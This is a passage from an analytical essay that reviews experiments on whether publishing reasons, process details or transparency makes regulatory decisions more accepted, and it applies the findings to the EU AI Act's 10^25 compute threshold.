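A second experiment had the opposite result. Ordinary citizens read newspaper articles in which Swedish health authorities stopped funding in vitro fertilisation to pay for more psychiatric care for teenagers. The articles varied in whether doctors or politicians had decided, whether they had consulted a panel of citizens, and how favourably the journalist presented it all. A control group learned only the decision.

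The control group trusted health-care institutions more than any other group did, including the people who read a favourable article about the citizens' panel. Because the articles described who decided and how, the experiment is better evidence about publishing the process than about publishing reasons.

De Fine Licht and Naurin explain the result with what the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock call taboo trade-offs. Most people know in a general way that governments have to limit what they spend on saving lives, but they find it offensive when someone openly weighs a life against money. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that transparency is therefore less effective when life, death or well-being is at stake. *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, a dissertation that draws together five experiments, found that justifications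 alone did at least as well as fuller openness, but that transparency could reduce legitimacy in life-and-death decisions.

That is awkward for AI thresholds, because comparing the losses from a threshold set too low with those from one set too high comes close to putting a price on lives. A body that cared only about public approval would leave the comparison out, even though critics need it more than almost anything else in the document.

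Openness can also frustrate people who have no way to respond. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite evidence that people who have a say but little influence may react worse than people who have no say. A detailed explanation of the 10^25 threshold might have had that effect on the people who helped with the EU's Code of Practice, because the Code could not change the threshold.

### Three Dutch regulators

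Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues ran a larger experiment about regulators themselves, reported in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* They surveyed 1,546 people, broadly representative of Dutch adults, each of whom read about the regulator of financial markets, health care or education.

A control group read only a general description of the regulator. Everyone else also read that the regulator had caught a lender, nursing home or school breaking the rules, given it a second chance, and eventually punished it. Some read nothing more, while others also read how the regulator had reached its decision, why, or both. The main reason given was to protect vulnerable customers, clients or pupils. Participants then answered nine questions about their trust in the regulator.

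Those who read about the decisions trusted the regulator more. The differences between the five groups accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in trust, once the analysis had set aside differences between the regulators. The published test result (F = 30.39, with about 310 people in the control group and 1,235 in the others) also gives a rough size for the gap in standard deviations:

√30.39 × √(1/310 + 1/1,235) ≈ 0.35

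A randomly chosen informed person would report more trust than a randomly chosen uninformed person about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the information made no difference.

But reasons added almost nothing to this. By the same calculation, people who read the regulator's reasons differed from the other informed groups by about 0.04 standard deviations, well within the margin of error. The exception was the education inspectorate, where reasons added about 0.28. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people saw little need for an explanation when the regulator punished a lender, since most already approved, but had more doubts about fining a school. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and one positive finding among three regulators is modest evidence.

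Information of any kind had no statistically significant effect for the financial regulator. The researchers suggest that finance may be too abstract and remote from daily life. Only 28 percent of participants had a reasonably good idea of what that regulator does, compared with 59 percent for the education inspectorate. In this respect, a compute threshold is more like financial supervision than a local school.

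Even the overall gain may have little to do with openness. The control group read about no decision, so the other groups may have just liked hearing that a regulator had punished a rule-breaker. The three regulators also paid for the data collection and employed three of the six authors, although the paper does report the disappointing result for finance.

*Administrative justice apologies and the limits of reason giving* also found no such benefit from giving reasons. In its survey experiment, 1,198 people considered a local authority's apology for mishandling a social care assessment. Accepting responsibility, offering a remedy and expressing regret all made people more satisfied with the apology and more trusting, but giving reasons did not.

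### Getting the outcome one wants

Whether people accept a decision depends more on what was decided than on how. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports 27 main experiments in Sweden that varied who made a decision and how. Some used invented stories. In others, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, to be either given to Doctors Without Borders or spent on a party. Getting the preferred outcome generally had about twice as much effect on acceptance as the procedure did.

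One of these experiments shows why a fairer procedure can achieve so little. The researchers asked 312 adults, recruited among travellers at Gothenburg's central station, about a ban on religious symbols in schools. Holding a referendum, instead of leaving the decision to experts, raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by 0.285. Each full point of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. The effect that passed through fairness was therefore:

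0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.108

A tiny direct effect in the opposite direction reduced the total effect to 0.097. By comparison, getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.397, and people who got it also thought the procedure was fairer.

Esaiasson and colleagues did not test whether giving reasons helps. But they think a direct vote is probably the most effective procedure a government has for winning acceptance, and a written explanation is unlikely to do much better. A developer that has to pay for extra safety tests is likely to judge the Commission's explanation partly by how much they cost.

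### Acceptance that a body has not earned

None of these experiments compared good reasons with bad ones, so a body might get the same benefit from reasons that don't support its threshold. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people about to use a photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was for five pages, 60 percent agreed without being given a reason, and 93 percent agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". A real reason did no better. When the request was for 20 pages, only a real reason increased agreement.

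Most citizens have little at stake in the wording of recital 111, like someone at a photocopier who is asked to let another person copy five pages first. They may accept that 10^25 captures "the most advanced models" without asking how many models that is. A company with millions of euros at stake is like someone asked to wait for 20 pages, and may want a more informative reason.

A body may not need to publish reasons to seem open. In an experiment with 1,099 participants, reported in *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht found that people's impression of how transparent a decision was depended more on what outside sources told them than on how transparent it was. People who thought the process transparent were more willing to accept the decision, but actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. Newspaper reports that the Commission has been open about its threshold may therefore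 affect public acceptance more than anything in the explanatory memorandum.

The appearance of openness doesn't reliably win trust either. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) ran two survey experiments on how people view agencies when information is available to the public, whether or not people look at it. The results were contrary to what they expected, and they concluded that the popular belief that transparency builds trust needs more critical examination.

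Satisfied readers are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good. It matters more whether somebody has checked the explanation, as GAO did with the presidents' reports.

### Newer experiments and different readers

Recent experiments with regulators mostly vary something other than the reasons for a rule. *Damage control* (Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways for a regulator to communicate after a failure, using a sample of 1,568 Danes. *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* reports an experiment in Slovakia and Finland that varied how independent, competent and warm the EU's food safety authority appeared. For *Regulators as guardians of trust*, researchers showed 5,303 people different disclosures about regulated companies, not about the regulator's own thinking.

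Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in six member states about pesticide regulation, the topic in these studies closest to a technical EU standard. They tested whether people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they support the procedure that produced it. This concerns the design of the procedure, however, which a body could improve without explaining any particular threshold.

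Experiments involving AI tend to treat it as a tool for making decisions, not as something to regulate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's personal experiences of policy issues and displayed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, even though every decision went against their own wishes. However, they heard from other citizens, not from the body that made the decision. The Commission could try something similar by publishing what small developers and victims of cyberattacks told it about the threshold.

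A larger online experiment, with 4,250 participants, did vary the reasons given for decisions. The decisions, some made by people and some by machines, were about where to settle refugees, who gets a day-care place and whom a university admits. Participants saw decisions as fairer when the reasons dealt with the particular case than when the reasons were abstract and formal or when there were none. The Commission could give case-specific reasons when it designates one company's model, but not for a general rule, which doesn't concern a particular case.

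In nearly all of this research, members of the public or students read a short text, usually about a decision with obvious losers, and usually react to it within minutes. The people who closely read the reasons for an AI threshold are mostly company lawyers, researchers and legislators. They have their own information, read the whole document, and return to it when the next threshold is due.

Such readers may be harder to satisfy with any explanation, weak or good, because people scrutinise an argument more closely when they dislike its conclusion. A company might use a candid admission of uncertainty in a lawsuit, while a member of the European Parliament might cite the same sentence as grounds for trusting the Commission. An average trust rating would hide that difference. Researchers would learn more by giving company lawyers and parliamentary staff either a boilerplate statement or a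 full one for the same threshold, then checking months later who had complained, complied or asked for a veto.

### If the effect is small

The evidence suggests that publishing reasons for a threshold would make it only slightly more acceptable to the public, if at all. How much this matters depends on why someone wants the reasons published.

People who think that bodies owe reasons to everyone can no longer support their view by promising regulators that candour will earn enough goodwill to be worth the effort. But Mashaw's and Forst's arguments don't depend on whether an explanation persuades anyone, and on Lazar's view, an explanation succeeds if it leads people to rightly reject a threshold.

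The experiment with case-by-case reasons mildly supports the view that reasons are owed only to people singled out by a decision. The Dutch results support it less, because learning about the decisions raised readers' trust in two of the three regulators even though those readers had no part in the cases of the lender, the nursing home or the school.

These experiments may reassure Vermeule's supporters. If acceptance depends mainly on the outcome, explaining that the body chose 10^25 because it is a round number probably won't turn many people against the threshold. But no participant read an admission that an exact figure had no reason behind it, so the experiments don't settle Murphy's worry about such candour.

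Opponents of publication can cite the students' ratings in favour of private deliberation, because students who had heard the reasons rated a closed meeting about as highly as most of the open ones. But the ratings also count against withholding the reasons, because the students rated the bare announcement lowest. The health-care experiment supports secrecy more, but only for a body that wants trust whether or not it deserves it.
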